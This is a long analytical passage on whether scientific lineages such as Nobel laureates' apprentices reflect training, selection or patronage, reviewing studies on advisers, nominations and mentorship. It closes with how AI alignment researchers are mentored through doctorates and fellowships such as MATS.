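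They estimated that an adviser one standard deviation better raised a student's progress by 0.54 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.64 more first-author papers in top journals during the doctorate. The effect remained when they considered only departures for reasons other than retirement, which students could hardly have foreseen. It also remained when they excluded papers written with the adviser, so the good advisers were not simply adding students' names to their own work.

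Kikuchi and Nakajima's study is probably the best evidence that individual advisers have a training effect. But they defined a good adviser as one whose students improve, not as one who is famous. They showed that advisers differ a lot in how much they help, and the best teacher in a department could still be an obscure professor. Lederberg's tribute to Ryan would fit that.

### Do stars improve a whole school?

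Studies of economists give more support to selection. In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder found that graduate students at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish if their supervisor had a strong research record. They attributed this to good researchers attracting and selecting better students, and found no independent effect of having an active researcher as supervisor.

Angrist and Diederichs found a similar split in their much larger American sample. Students with at least one adviser in the top tenth for research published 0.70 more papers in influential journals in the six years after graduating. Among the continuous measures, the record of the adviser's previous students was the best predictor. A current student published 0.43 more papers for each extra paper those former students had averaged.

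They then repeated the analysis for whole schools. If a famous adviser attracts Princeton's best students without improving them, that adviser's students will do well, but Princeton's average will be the same as if they had chosen other advisers. If the adviser does improve students, the average should rise when the adviser arrives and fall when the adviser leaves.

Most of the advantages shrank or became too uncertain to interpret. When star advisers moved between schools, their new school's graduates showed little visible improvement. The advisers' own research output was the exception and still predicted better results for students at the level of the school. So productive researchers may well help their students, but a long list of successful former students seems to reflect whom an adviser attracts more than how much the adviser helps them.

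That is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on lineages, because a list of successful former students makes a lineage look impressive. The estimates are imprecise and cover only eight schools, so they cannot show that such advisers have no effect. They also concern ordinary publications in economics, not prizes in science.

The German and American results may both be right. A Harvard student who misses out on a famous adviser can find another excellent one in the same department, so one more star makes little difference. At Göttingen in 1934, more than half of the potential advisers in the department had gone. On this reading, a student gains a lot from having good researchers nearby and much less from having the most celebrated one. Masters could still have mattered in Zuckerman's cases, but their prizes would be a poor guide to who else could have trained their students as well.

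The largest recent study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), examines advisers' age more than their eminence. It compared 250,838 adviser-student pairs from 312 American universities. Students of early-career advisers published more, were cited more and had 27.5% higher odds of a faculty job than students of late-career advisers. This suggests that Zuckerman's laureates lost nothing by joining their masters before the masters were famous, and may have received more of the masters' time.

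Students of late-career advisers did slightly more disruptive work, meaning work that later researchers cite without also citing what it built on. But the advantage appeared only among students whose work after graduation was most disruptive, and those at the lower end did better with early-career advisers. The advantage was also no longer significant once Hong and colleagues controlled for how disruptive the advisers' own work was. Perhaps only strong students can use what an experienced adviser has to teach, or perhaps strong students with unusual ideas look for advisers who share them. Hong and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had no sudden departures or random assignments to study.

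For laureates, a more informative comparison would be between the students a future laureate accepted and those he or she nearly accepted. Suppose a master had one place and two applicants who seemed equally good, and took the one who could start in September. If the students accepted this way did much better than those rejected, selection could not explain the difference. Some of the letters probably survive in the masters' papers, but even Rutherford may have turned away too few near-equals for a reliable comparison of prizes.

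## Reputation and nomination as routes to the prize

Laureates can help their apprentices win a Nobel Prize without teaching them anything. Scientists read the apprentices' papers because of the laureates' reputations, letters from the laureates help them get jobs, and the laureates can nominate them for the prize. If such patronage produced most of the lineages, they would be poor evidence of how scientists acquire judgment.

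### The Matthew effect

A physics laureate told Zuckerman that "the world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit" and that the credit tends to go to people who are already famous. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who have and taking from those who have not. The effect gives famous scientists too much credit for a contribution while unknown scientists get too little for a comparable one. Merton admitted in 1973 that he had used so much of Zuckerman's interview material that she should have been co-author of his paper on the effect, and he repeated the admission in 1988 in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*.

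To demonstrate the Matthew effect, a researcher has to compare scientists of unequal fame who did the same work. Merton pointed to joint papers and to discoveries that two people made independently. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, for example, published two papers side by side on their joint work, each as first author of one. Lewontin was better known, and by 1985 the paper he headed had 525 citations, while Hubby's had 310. The two men thought this a clear case of the effect, but it is less clear because the papers differed in content. Hubby's described a method, and Lewontin's reported what the method had revealed about natural populations. The population geneticists they were writing for may have cared more about the results.

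At first, the Matthew effect hurts apprentices, because readers assume that the master had the ideas. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane expected this to happen to his student S. K. Roy, who had run experiments on improving rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit. But Roy had no doctorate, so Haldane predicted that people would decide "either the research is no good, or I did it".

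The damage is often temporary, according to the laureates Merton quotes. If the apprentice later does good work alone, colleagues think better of the earlier joint papers too, and the association with a great scientist becomes an asset. Apprentices who never become independent don't get the credit back. This could partly explain why Ma and colleagues found that students who wrote most of their papers with their mentors rarely won prizes.

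A famous co-author also attracts readers. Any one chemist reads only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, according to a study Merton cites. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would get too little credit.

Many laureates compromised by signing the paper but listing a junior colleague first. In 1967 Zuckerman reported that laureates exercised "noblesse oblige" in arranging authorship, and that their publications confirmed what they had told her. Laureates who were eminent before the prize began doing this earlier in their careers than those who were not, and both groups did it much more after winning. One said that people would credit him even if his name came last, so he wanted the others to have "a bit more glory".

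Merton doubted that this generosity did much to correct the imbalance, but it complicates the study of apprentices, because a first authorship given out of kindness makes an apprentice's early record look stronger than it was. Zuckerman also found that most of the laureates' collaborations ended soon after the award. Apprentices who had worked with a master before the prize therefore probably got little more of this help once the master was most famous.

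### From credit to resources

Zuckerman argued that credit for finished work also brings resources for further work, so advantages accumulate. In Merton's account, when some scientists start with better training, positions or equipment, the gap between them and other scientists keeps widening until something counteracts it.

Small advantages could produce a lineage this way. Suppose a famous master's apprentice is 1.5 times as likely as an equally able rival to get a good first job. Suppose the apprentice then has the same advantage in winning a large grant, attracting strong students and winning a prize, each time compared with rivals who also passed the previous stage. These four advantages make the apprentice about five times as likely to win the prize, which is roughly the raw difference Ma and colleagues found between future prizewinners' students and other students. An apprentice who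 wins becomes a famous master, whose own apprentices start with the same advantages.

The numbers are invented. Lederberg doubted that Zuckerman had shown that the real process works this way, because early and late success might have a common cause, most obviously ability.

Lederberg also wanted her to be more precise. In her draft, she cast "considerable doubt" on the idea that differences in scientists' performance reflect equally large differences in their initial capacities. He found this hard to quarrel with because it "lets different readers get what they want to see out of it". He asked her to graph performance against initial capacity, estimate the slope, and say how much accident disturbed the relationship, and he made some rough sketches of the graph. The request was reasonable, because "considerable doubt" is compatible with ability explaining most of the difference or very little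 of it. Still, a laureate has an obvious interest in believing that ability explains success, and Lederberg conceded that people might have predicted his reaction.

Suppose that 40% of young scientists who win a certain fellowship later become professors at leading universities, compared with 10% of those who do not. If the fellowship itself helps their careers, giving one to an extra applicant should greatly improve that applicant's chances. If able people tend to get both the fellowship and the professorship, an extra fellowship would change nothing. Both explanations fit the 40% and 10%, so collecting more such figures would not show which is right.

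A researcher could separate the effects of reputation from those of ability by finding advantages that scientists received for reasons unrelated to their ability. For example, two applicants might have tied for the last fellowship, or an editor could send the same manuscript to some reviewers under a famous name and to others under an unknown one. A researcher could also compare apprentices whose masters died before the apprentices became serious candidates with those whose masters were still alive. The masters who died had already taught their apprentices but could no longer nominate them. If both groups win about equally often, nominations by masters probably matter little.

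### What the nomination archives show

The Nobel archives are the most direct evidence on patronage, but researchers can only use the older records. *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection* (Gallotti and De Domenico, 2019) analysed about 17,000 nominations from 1901 to 1965, including those for literature and peace. It compared people whom an earlier laureate had nominated in their first year as candidates with people who had no such support.

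Candidates with a laureate's support were on average 250% more likely to win, which, taken literally, means 3.5 times as likely. They also tended to have more nominations, but that did not explain the whole difference. A candidate without such support needed 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to have the same chance of winning.

According to Dolton and Tol, a 2021 analysis by The Economist also showed that nominations by laureates carried great weight in physics, chemistry and medicine. Gallotti and De Domenico had reported this finding in a scholarly study two years earlier, though it is unclear whether The Economist used their study.

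Gallotti and De Domenico think the committees trust laureates' opinions more than other people's. That is plausible, but laureates may also be better at recognizing prize-worthy work, in which case their candidates would do well even if the committees ignored who nominated them. Matching candidates on the number of nominations does not rule this out, because their discoveries may still differ in quality.

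They also found 363 laureates in the largest connected group of nominators and nominees, compared with about 315 when they assigned the prizes at random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because winners of the science prizes gain the right to nominate, which gives them more chances to be connected whether or not their nominations have any special influence.

More importantly for lineages, their data do not record who taught whom. A laureate who nominates a candidate need not have taught them. Enrico Fermi won the 1938 physics prize after three earlier laureates, Erwin Schrödinger, Arthur Compton and Clinton Davisson, nominated him that year, and none of them had trained him. So the study shows that a laureate's nomination predicts success, but not how often laureates nominated their own students or how those students fared. Matching the nomination records with the Academic Family Tree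 could answer both questions.

Nominators chose scientists from their own country more often than chance would predict, and this tendency was stronger in medicine than in chemistry or physics. Some of these nominees must have been former students, but many were probably just people whose work the nominators knew.

Gallotti and De Domenico also built a computer simulation to study how long an established group can dominate a prize. The simulated nominators prefer candidates who resemble them, and candidates with more nominations are more likely to win. All the original nominators belong to one group. That group's share of the prizes gradually falls, but it falls more slowly if past winners automatically become nominators, as they do for the real prize. In their example, men initially controlled the prize, but the same thing could happen with a school of research. The simulation assumes the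 favouritism, so it can only show what effects favouritism would have.

A rough calculation shows how much nominations could contribute to Zuckerman's 52%. It assumes that a laureate's support makes a candidate 3.5 times as likely to win, that laureates nominate all their prize-worthy apprentices, and that no other candidate has a laureate's support. Even with these assumptions, which exaggerate the effect of patronage, about 24 of every 100 prize-worthy candidates would need to have had a laureate master for such apprentices to make up 52% of the winners (24 × 3.5 = 84, against 76 for everyone else).

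Nominations might have doubled the share of winners with laureate masters. But laureates have trained far fewer than 24% of scientists, so something earlier in the candidates' careers must explain why so many of them had such masters. That could be teaching, selection or a job the master arranged.

### Tol's study of the economics prize

Researchers cannot yet do the same for economics. The secrecy period for the first economics prizes has ended, but Dolton and Tol report that the Academy has not released the records of the first eight years and did not answer their request for access. In *Nobel begets Nobel in economics*, Tol (2023) instead examined which plausible candidates won.

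Tol began with a list of past winners and other economists whose work seemed worthy of the prize, mostly because it was heavily cited. An economist counted as a candidate in every year they were alive, over 40 and yet to win. There were 53 candidates in 1970, 119 at the peak in 2004 and 75 in 2022.

Tol then measured how close each candidate was to earlier laureates. A candidate got one point for each professor who had already won, half a point for each professor's professor who had won, a third of a point for the generation before that, and so on. Someone with one laureate professor and one laureate great-grandprofessor would have 1.33 points. Tol divided each candidate's points by the highest total that year, so the best-connected candidate scored 1. If that candidate had 2.67 points, someone with 1.33 would score 0.5. He calculated closeness to laureate students in the same way, working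 down the family tree. For fellow students, he used the proportion of professors two people shared.

Candidates were more likely to win if they were close to students or fellow students who were laureates, and less likely if they were close to teachers who were. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, concludes that the best strategy is to have a laureate among your students.

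| Study | Laureate teachers | Laureate students | Laureate fellow students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tol | Lower the chance | Raise the chance | Raise the chance |
| Tol, leaving out fellow students | Positive, not significant | – | – |
| Dolton and Tol, main model | Not significant | Raise the chance | Not significant |

The sizes of Tol's estimates are hard to believe. His model gives a candidate with the closest possible ties to laureate students and fellow students more than an 80% chance of winning in a given year, although no more than 4% of candidates won in any year. The direction of the student effect is more credible, because Dolton and Tol found it again with 374 candidates and many more controls.

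### Why laureate teachers may still help

Tol's comparison includes only people who were already candidates, so it leaves out whatever laureate teachers did to help their students become candidates. The result therefore does not show that laureate teachers harm their students.

Comparing only candidates for the prize can be misleading. Suppose 100 students have laureate teachers and 1,000 do not, and 20 from each group become candidates. Four of the candidates with laureate teachers win, compared with six of the others. Among candidates, a laureate teacher appears to be a disadvantage (20% win, against 30%). But for a student choosing a teacher, the relevant figure is the chance of winning from the start, which is 4% with a laureate teacher and 0.6% without.

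The negative effect also depends on including fellow students in the analysis. Laureate teachers often have several students who win; Wassily Leontief had four. A candidate with a laureate teacher is therefore likely to have laureate fellow students too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Tol left out fellow students, the effect of laureate teachers became positive but was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, *Nobel Students Beget Nobel Professors* (2022), found no significant effect of laureate teachers in either direction. Having a laureate teacher therefore seems to make no clear difference once an economist is a serious candidate.

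That is still a problem for the patronage explanation, which predicts that laureate teachers help considerably at this stage. Tol also separated living teachers from dead ones, who cannot nominate anyone. If teachers' nominations mattered much, candidates with living laureate teachers should have had an advantage, but the estimated effect was negative for both groups and significant only for living teachers.

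Tol's lists of winners support the same conclusion. Twenty-seven economists won after one of their professors had won, and for ten of them, the laureate professor Tol names died before the student won. Robert Shiller won ten years after Franco Modigliani died, and Angus Deaton won 24 years after Richard Stone died. Some of these professors may have nominated their students earlier, but none was alive to argue for them when they won.

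Esther Duflo's family tree is misleading for a different reason. All three of her professors became laureates, but none had won before her, so she is not among the 27. Joshua Angrist won two years later. A family tree drawn afterwards suggests that laureates sponsored her, but her teachers did not yet have a laureate's right to nominate.

In economics, there is more evidence of students helping their teachers win. Dolton and Tol count eight economists who won after one of their students did. Robert Wilson, for instance, won in 2020, after his students Alvin Roth and Bengt Holmström. New laureates may lobby for the people who taught them, or a prize may draw the committee's attention to the earlier work the student built on. In either case, some teachers and students are both laureates partly because the student won first.

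Tol's finding about fellow students also fits the lobbying explanation, because only those who had won within the previous ten years had an effect. But a committee that has just honoured one member of a research group may also be more aware of the others. Dolton and Tol say they cannot tell from their data whether the pattern reflects favouritism or excellent people gathering in the same places.

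Tol also checked whether a prize brings more attention to the winner's academic relatives, as one might expect from the Matthew effect. After a professor won, citations to the student's work rose significantly in only 3 of 23 cases. The test was crude, and it covered only students who later won the prize themselves. Many of them were probably famous already, whereas the Matthew effect should matter most for people who are still unknown.

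### Prizes and the quality of the work

Patronage most plausibly explains which worthy candidate wins, and when. There are always more worthy candidates than prizes. Of the 598 people nominated in physics or chemistry between 1901 and 1950, only 104 won, according to Physics World's *Nobel population 1901-50*. When a committee has to choose among several excellent discoveries, a respected nominator who writes every year could easily determine which one wins.

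Before he won the prize in 1958, Lederberg knew little about how the committees worked and assumed that older geneticists would receive it first. He had not expected the process to be so social, and later wrote that he had thought the prize "much more nearly accidental and formal" than it turned out to be.

Patronage explains the quality of the work less well, because a nomination comes after the discovery and cannot improve it. Nominations also cannot explain why German mathematics students published fewer dissertations in top journals after their professors were gone, or why Japanese physics students with better advisers published more papers of their own.

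A master's reputation can affect an apprentice's work if it brings resources early enough. A master who gets an apprentice a job in a well-equipped laboratory makes better experiments possible, even without teaching any scientific judgment. Accumulation of advantage is therefore a stronger alternative to the training explanation than nomination is.

Most of Tol's candidates for the economics prize had some connection to an earlier laureate, but those with a laureate teacher had no clear advantage over the others. If laureate teachers do make a difference, they probably do so mostly before their students become candidates, while the students are learning, finding jobs and doing the work they become known for.

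## Keeping or leaving a teacher's problems and methods

Hans Krebs learned a method and a habit of checking his facts in Otto Warburg's laboratory, then used both on a different problem. Other apprentices keep the teacher's topic but change the method, or remember little except how the teacher treated students.

Some of what an apprentice copies will be bad. A worn-out topic usually becomes obvious when the results stop coming, but a poor standard of work can last much longer because the apprentice uses that same standard to judge whether anything is wrong.

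*Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* (Sandrone and Ntonia, 2022) draws on interviews with eight former master's students and eleven academics at a British university. The academics disagreed about what had lasted from their training. One senior academic said the techniques he learned during his doctorate had started his whole career. Another thought the topic of a doctorate was almost irrelevant compared with "the way you've approached it". A more junior colleague had no particular role model and tried to adopt whatever he liked from everyone he met. All eleven had got academic jobs, so their answers cannot show which approach works best.

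### Two mentors with different expertise

Most life scientists who stay in research work under one supervisor for a doctorate and another as a postdoctoral researcher. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of mentor using 18,856 "triplets" from the Academic Family Tree, each made up of a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. The triplets cover 12,853 trainees, most of them neuroscientists, because some trainees had several mentors of one kind.

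Trainees counted as successful if they later trained at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, because this usually requires a stable research job in the life sciences. Sixty per cent of the trainees had trained nobody.

Liénard and colleagues judged whether two people worked on similar topics by comparing the words in their abstracts, leaving out papers the two had written together. They gave more weight to rare words, which distinguish topics better than common ones. Trainees were more likely to stay in research if their papers resembled those of either mentor, but less likely if the two mentors' papers resembled each other. Liénard and colleagues concluded that trainees do best when they combine the expertise of two dissimilar mentors. For example, someone who learned to record from single neurons in one laboratory and to breed mutant mice in another could do experiments that few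 people in either laboratory could.

The evidence for combining mentors' ideas is weaker than the evidence for having dissimilar mentors. When Liénard and colleagues put all the factors in one regression, having dissimilar mentors and working on topics close to the postdoctoral mentor's both still predicted success. They dropped similarity to the doctoral mentor because it did not improve the predictions, so it is unclear how much the successful trainees had kept from their first laboratory.

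Postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones. For each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of staying in research were 8.9% higher, and trainees who stayed trained people at a 2.6% higher rate. Liénard and colleagues checked whether successful trainees had simply moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving subfield, and found no significant sign of either. Selection and patronage could still explain part of the difference, because postdoctoral mentors, unlike doctoral supervisors, can choose applicants by their finished doctoral work, and they often write the most important reference for the next job. The final regression used only 2,109 triplets, because many records were incomplete and recent trainees had not had time to train anyone.

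These results are about first jobs, so they don't necessarily conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that students who left their mentors' topics won more prizes. A department may prefer to hire a candidate whose work clearly belongs to a successful line of research, while prizes tend to go to people who started something new. An apprentice might therefore do well to stay fairly close to a mentor's topic at first and leave it later.

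Combining different kinds of expertise is also risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students with several supervisors went on to supervise more students than those with only one. Those whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. Liénard and colleagues could easily have missed some of these failures, because everyone in their data had reached a postdoctoral position.

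They did find one possible disadvantage of staying within a lineage. Trainees were less likely to continue in research if their two mentors were close academic relatives, such as former students of the same person. Such mentors also tend to work on similar topics, and this overlap, rather than the academic relationship, may explain the finding.

### Whether students inherit a skill at mentoring

A master might also pass on skill at training others, which would help explain how lineages last. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, tested this on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured mentoring by the number of students each mathematician trained. This measure is crude because it doesn't reflect the quality of the training, but mathematicians who trained more students also published more, and members of the US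 National Academy of Sciences trained many more students than other mathematicians.

Malmgren and colleagues needed to know how many students a mathematician would have trained if the choice of mentor made no difference. Like Chariker and colleagues, they compared the real family tree with shuffled copies, but they shuffled the students instead of the prizes:

1. They kept every mathematician's graduation year and number of students, and the years in which each mentor's students graduated.
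2. They swapped students at random between mentors, but only students who had graduated in the same year. This prevented changes in the job market from affecting the comparison.
3. In a second version, they swapped students only between mentors who had also graduated in the same year as each other, so that the age gap between mentor and student stayed the same.
4. They made 1,000 shuffled trees of each kind.

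The real tree differed from the shuffled ones in three ways. The last column of the table shows what each difference would mean for students who trained ten people on average in the shuffled trees.

| Students the mentor trained in total | When the student graduated | Student's own number of students | If the expected number were 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | At any point in the mentor's career | 37% more than expected | 13.7 |
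| 10 or more | First third of the mentor's career | 29% more than expected | 12.9 |
| 10 or more | Last third of the mentor's career | 31% fewer than expected | 6.9 |

Students whose mentors trained only one or two people went on to train more people than would be expected if they had simply copied their mentors. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that mentors with few students may give each one more attention. Or these mentors and students may choose each other in a way that favours students with an aptitude for mentoring. The records could also have contributed, because people compiling a genealogy are probably more likely to look up an obscure mentor if one of that mentor's students became well known.

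The result for late students is even harder to explain if mentors pass on a skill. A mathematician who trained at least ten people presumably knew as much about mentoring at 60 as at 35, yet the later students trained far fewer people. Perhaps the mentor had less time for each of them. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who wanted to train many people may have sought out these mentors early in the mentors' careers, while less ambitious students came later.

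In the life sciences, by contrast, Liénard and colleagues found that older postdoctoral mentors slightly improved a trainee's chances of staying in research, while the doctoral mentor's age made no difference. A senior biologist may have a well-funded laboratory and many contacts, which matter less to a mathematician. The two studies also cover different periods and stages of training. Neither shows that students learn how to mentor from their own mentors, though they probably learn something.

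### Kuhn's case for a narrow training

Learning from several people takes time away from mastering one tradition. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, thought that scientists must be deeply committed to a single tradition to change it.

At a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent, psychologists stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. As Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, Kuhn replied that creative science depends just as much on convergent thinking, which keeps scientists within a shared tradition. In a 1961 talk, "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", he called dogmatic commitment "instrumental in making the sciences the most consistently revolutionary of all human activities".

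Kuhn reasoned that scientists notice an anomaly only if they know precisely what to expect. The more exact and far-reaching their theory is, the smaller the discrepancies they can detect. Those who have worked most faithfully within a theory are therefore the most likely to discover where it fails.

Nineteenth-century astronomers, for example, found that Mercury's orbit shifts faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. Nobody could have found this difference without thorough training in Newtonian calculations and a good deal of faith in them. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

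This argument works only when a tradition makes predictions that can clearly fail. Newton's theory made a numerical prediction about Mercury's orbit that astronomers could check, but a master's taste in problems makes no such prediction. Kuhn's argument therefore supports strict training in theory and technique much better than it supports strict loyalty to a master's taste. The traditions he had in mind also belonged to whole scientific communities, so an apprentice can be an orthodox biochemist and still think that the master has chosen the wrong enzyme to study.

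### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on American life scientists.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It used the contents of published articles to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed the same trend before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the difference that appeared afterwards.

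After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. The newcomers' articles were also more likely to become important:

| How often other scientists cited the article, compared with others from the same year | Change in the number of articles by non-collaborators |
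|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research, much of it from outside the subfield. They did not usually overturn the dead scientist's findings. So the eminent scientists' schools were not necessarily wrong, but they seem to have missed some useful ideas from elsewhere.

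The stars had rarely kept newcomers out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. The increase was larger where the star had been especially accomplished, and it seemed smaller where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions. Many of these last comparisons are too imprecise to be conclusive.

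Azoulay and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published with the star as a collaborator, so the group includes many people besides former apprentices. Collaborators' output may have fallen because they had depended on the star's ideas, laboratory or money, or because they now felt free to work on something else. Science as a whole did not clearly gain, because the newcomers had moved from other subfields and so published no more in total than before. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions.

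Their results are more compatible with Kuhn's argument than they first appear. The newcomers were outsiders to a small subfield, but most were experienced biomedical researchers who shared its basic theories and techniques. Kuhn observed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the people who invent a new framework are nearly always very young or new to the field. The evidence favours thorough training in the discipline, but not lifelong attachment to one person's research area within it.

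### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

A lineage can also pass on a standard of work that eventually leads its members into error, as happened to a group of Italian mathematicians who were among the best in the world in their field.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry studied algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere. From the 1890s, Guido Castelnuovo and his younger collaborator Federigo Enriques sorted these surfaces into families, working out much of the theory on long walks through Rome. Francesco Severi, who had been Enriques's assistant for a time, became the school's third leading member. According to De Toffoli and Fontanari's *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022), mathematicians still regard the classification of surfaces as a breakthrough, although its methods do not meet the modern standard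 of proof.

The Italians had a carefully considered idea of rigour that differed from today's. Enriques distinguished small-scale from large-scale rigour, roughly the correctness of each step and the soundness of the theory as a whole. Severi made a similar distinction between formal and substantial rigour. Neither man saw intuition as the opposite of rigour, so an argument with a gap could satisfy them if an experienced geometer could see that the result was right and fitted the rest of the theory.

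This worked for a long time. Castelnuovo later described how he and Enriques had built a large collection of example surfaces and tested their ideas on them. Their intuition came from these examples and was usually right.

Italian algebraic geometers did notice gaps in their proofs. In 1904 Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about families of curves on surfaces, and in 1921 Severi pointed out a serious flaw in it. But the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem by a different method in 1910, so geometers knew it was true. Enriques's proof seemed only to need fixing, and he kept working on it for years. Geometers did not have a complete algebraic proof until the 1960s. If the theorem had turned out to be false, that would have been a much clearer warning that their standard of proof was too low.

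The false theorems came later, when Severi led the school and was working on questions where he had far fewer examples to test his intuition. In 1934 he claimed a general result about sets of points on surfaces, but in 1968 the American mathematician David Mumford showed that it was false for a large class of surfaces. In 1946 Severi claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, a type of sharp point, but in 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

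Younger members of the school were badly placed to object because they had learned from the same people what a convincing argument looked like. A gap that would have troubled an outsider seemed normal to them. De Toffoli and Fontanari distinguish objectivity as faithfulness to the facts from objectivity as agreement between people. Agreement among the school's members became a poor guide to the facts once they had all learned to judge proofs the same way.

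Severi's authority probably made objections harder still. In a letter in *Francesco Severi* (2018), Severi complained that Beniamino Segre, a younger geometer and his former assistant, had drafted an account of Italian geometry without mentioning that Severi was "the only one among living Italian algebraic geometers who has created a school". He also wrote that Segre did not yet understand algebraic geometry deeply enough to have a reliable view of it. The letter is about credit, not proofs, but a junior colleague who received it would have hesitated to question one of Severi's theorems.

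### Close training and independence

Oscar Zariski came from the same school but avoided its fate. He took his doctorate under Castelnuovo in Rome in 1924 and moved to the United States a few years later. While writing a book on algebraic surfaces, published in 1935, he went through the Italian proofs in detail and became unhappy with them. He spent much of the rest of his career rebuilding the subject with modern algebra. Mumford, who disproved Severi's claim, was Zariski's student and therefore also belonged to Castelnuovo's lineage.

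Zariski kept his Italian teachers' problems and much of their intuition, but replaced their methods and their standard of proof. He could do this partly because he knew their work thoroughly, as Kuhn would have expected. Someone who had only heard that the proofs were unreliable might have rejected the theorems too, though most of them were true.

He also had access to a second tradition, that of algebraists elsewhere who had recently developed exact methods he could apply to the Italian problems. They had no reason to accept an argument just because Severi did. Liénard and colleagues' results suggest that dissimilar mentors also help in more ordinary careers, though Wuestman and colleagues' results suggest that some students will fail to combine what they learn. The second mentor probably needs to come from a different lineage, or at least to disagree with the first about something important.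 This is hard to arrange in a small field where a few people do most of the mentoring, such as AI alignment research.

It also helped that Castelnuovo did not expect loyalty. Zariski recalled Castelnuovo telling him repeatedly that the school's methods had reached a dead end. Few masters are so frank about their own work, and an apprentice who still needs a reference may not be able to disagree with a master who is less frank. By the time Zariski's book appeared, he had a university post on another continent, and Severi had little power over his career.

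An independent apprentice can still be wrong, so a field also needs a way to find out whether the master or the apprentice is right. In geometry, a counterexample can settle the matter, even if it takes 50 years to find, and in biochemistry an experiment may settle it within a week. Without such a test, an apprentice who breaks with a master's standard has no good way of knowing whether the new one is better.

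## How alignment researchers learn judgment from mentors

Hans Krebs worked in Otto Warburg's laboratory for four years. People learning AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what humans intend, often start with a ten- or twelve-week program in which they meet a mentor for about an hour a week. At least one participant became a mentor in the next intake.

### Doctorates, company teams and fellowships

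A doctorate takes the longest, usually four to six years, mostly under one supervisor. Many alignment mentors trained this way, but often in another subject. MATS, a large fellowship programme, lists 11 mentors from the AI company Anthropic on its *Anthropic* page. Among them, Trenton Bricken has a doctorate in systems biology from Harvard, and Jack Lindsey did his at Columbia's centre for theoretical neuroscience.

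Some people in the field doubt that a doctorate is worth finishing. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said students should use a doctorate to gain skills and leave as soon as something better comes along.

A junior researcher on a company team can watch colleagues make decisions every day, with no fixed end date. But they have to be hired first, and short fellowships have become one way to do that.

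MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs in Berkeley, California, and London. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, and about 80% of those who apply to stay on get funding for another 6 to 12 months. MATS scheduled its autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December and the next one for January 2027.

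Applicants to MATS choose broad subjects first and then individual mentors, who rank the applicants. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this to applying to doctoral supervisors. An unsigned analysis of the programme's selection records, MATS (2026), reports about 2,200 applicants for the summer and about 120 offers, or roughly one offer for every 18 applicants.

MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with a mentor, and the mentors make their own arrangements beyond that:

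| Mentors in 2026 | Regular meetings | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | At least 1 hour a week, often 2 to 3 | Mentor and fellow, within the center's research goals |
| Agent foundations (theory of when people can trust AI) | 1 hour alone and 2 hours in a group each week | Mentor and fellow, by about week two |
| Arthur Conmy (interpretability) | 1 hour a week in a group | Mentor and fellow talk through ideas |
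| Anthropic | Weekly, with the mentor and collaborators | Mentors pitch projects, and fellows state preferences after a week of trials |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | 1 hour a week | The mentors set the direction |

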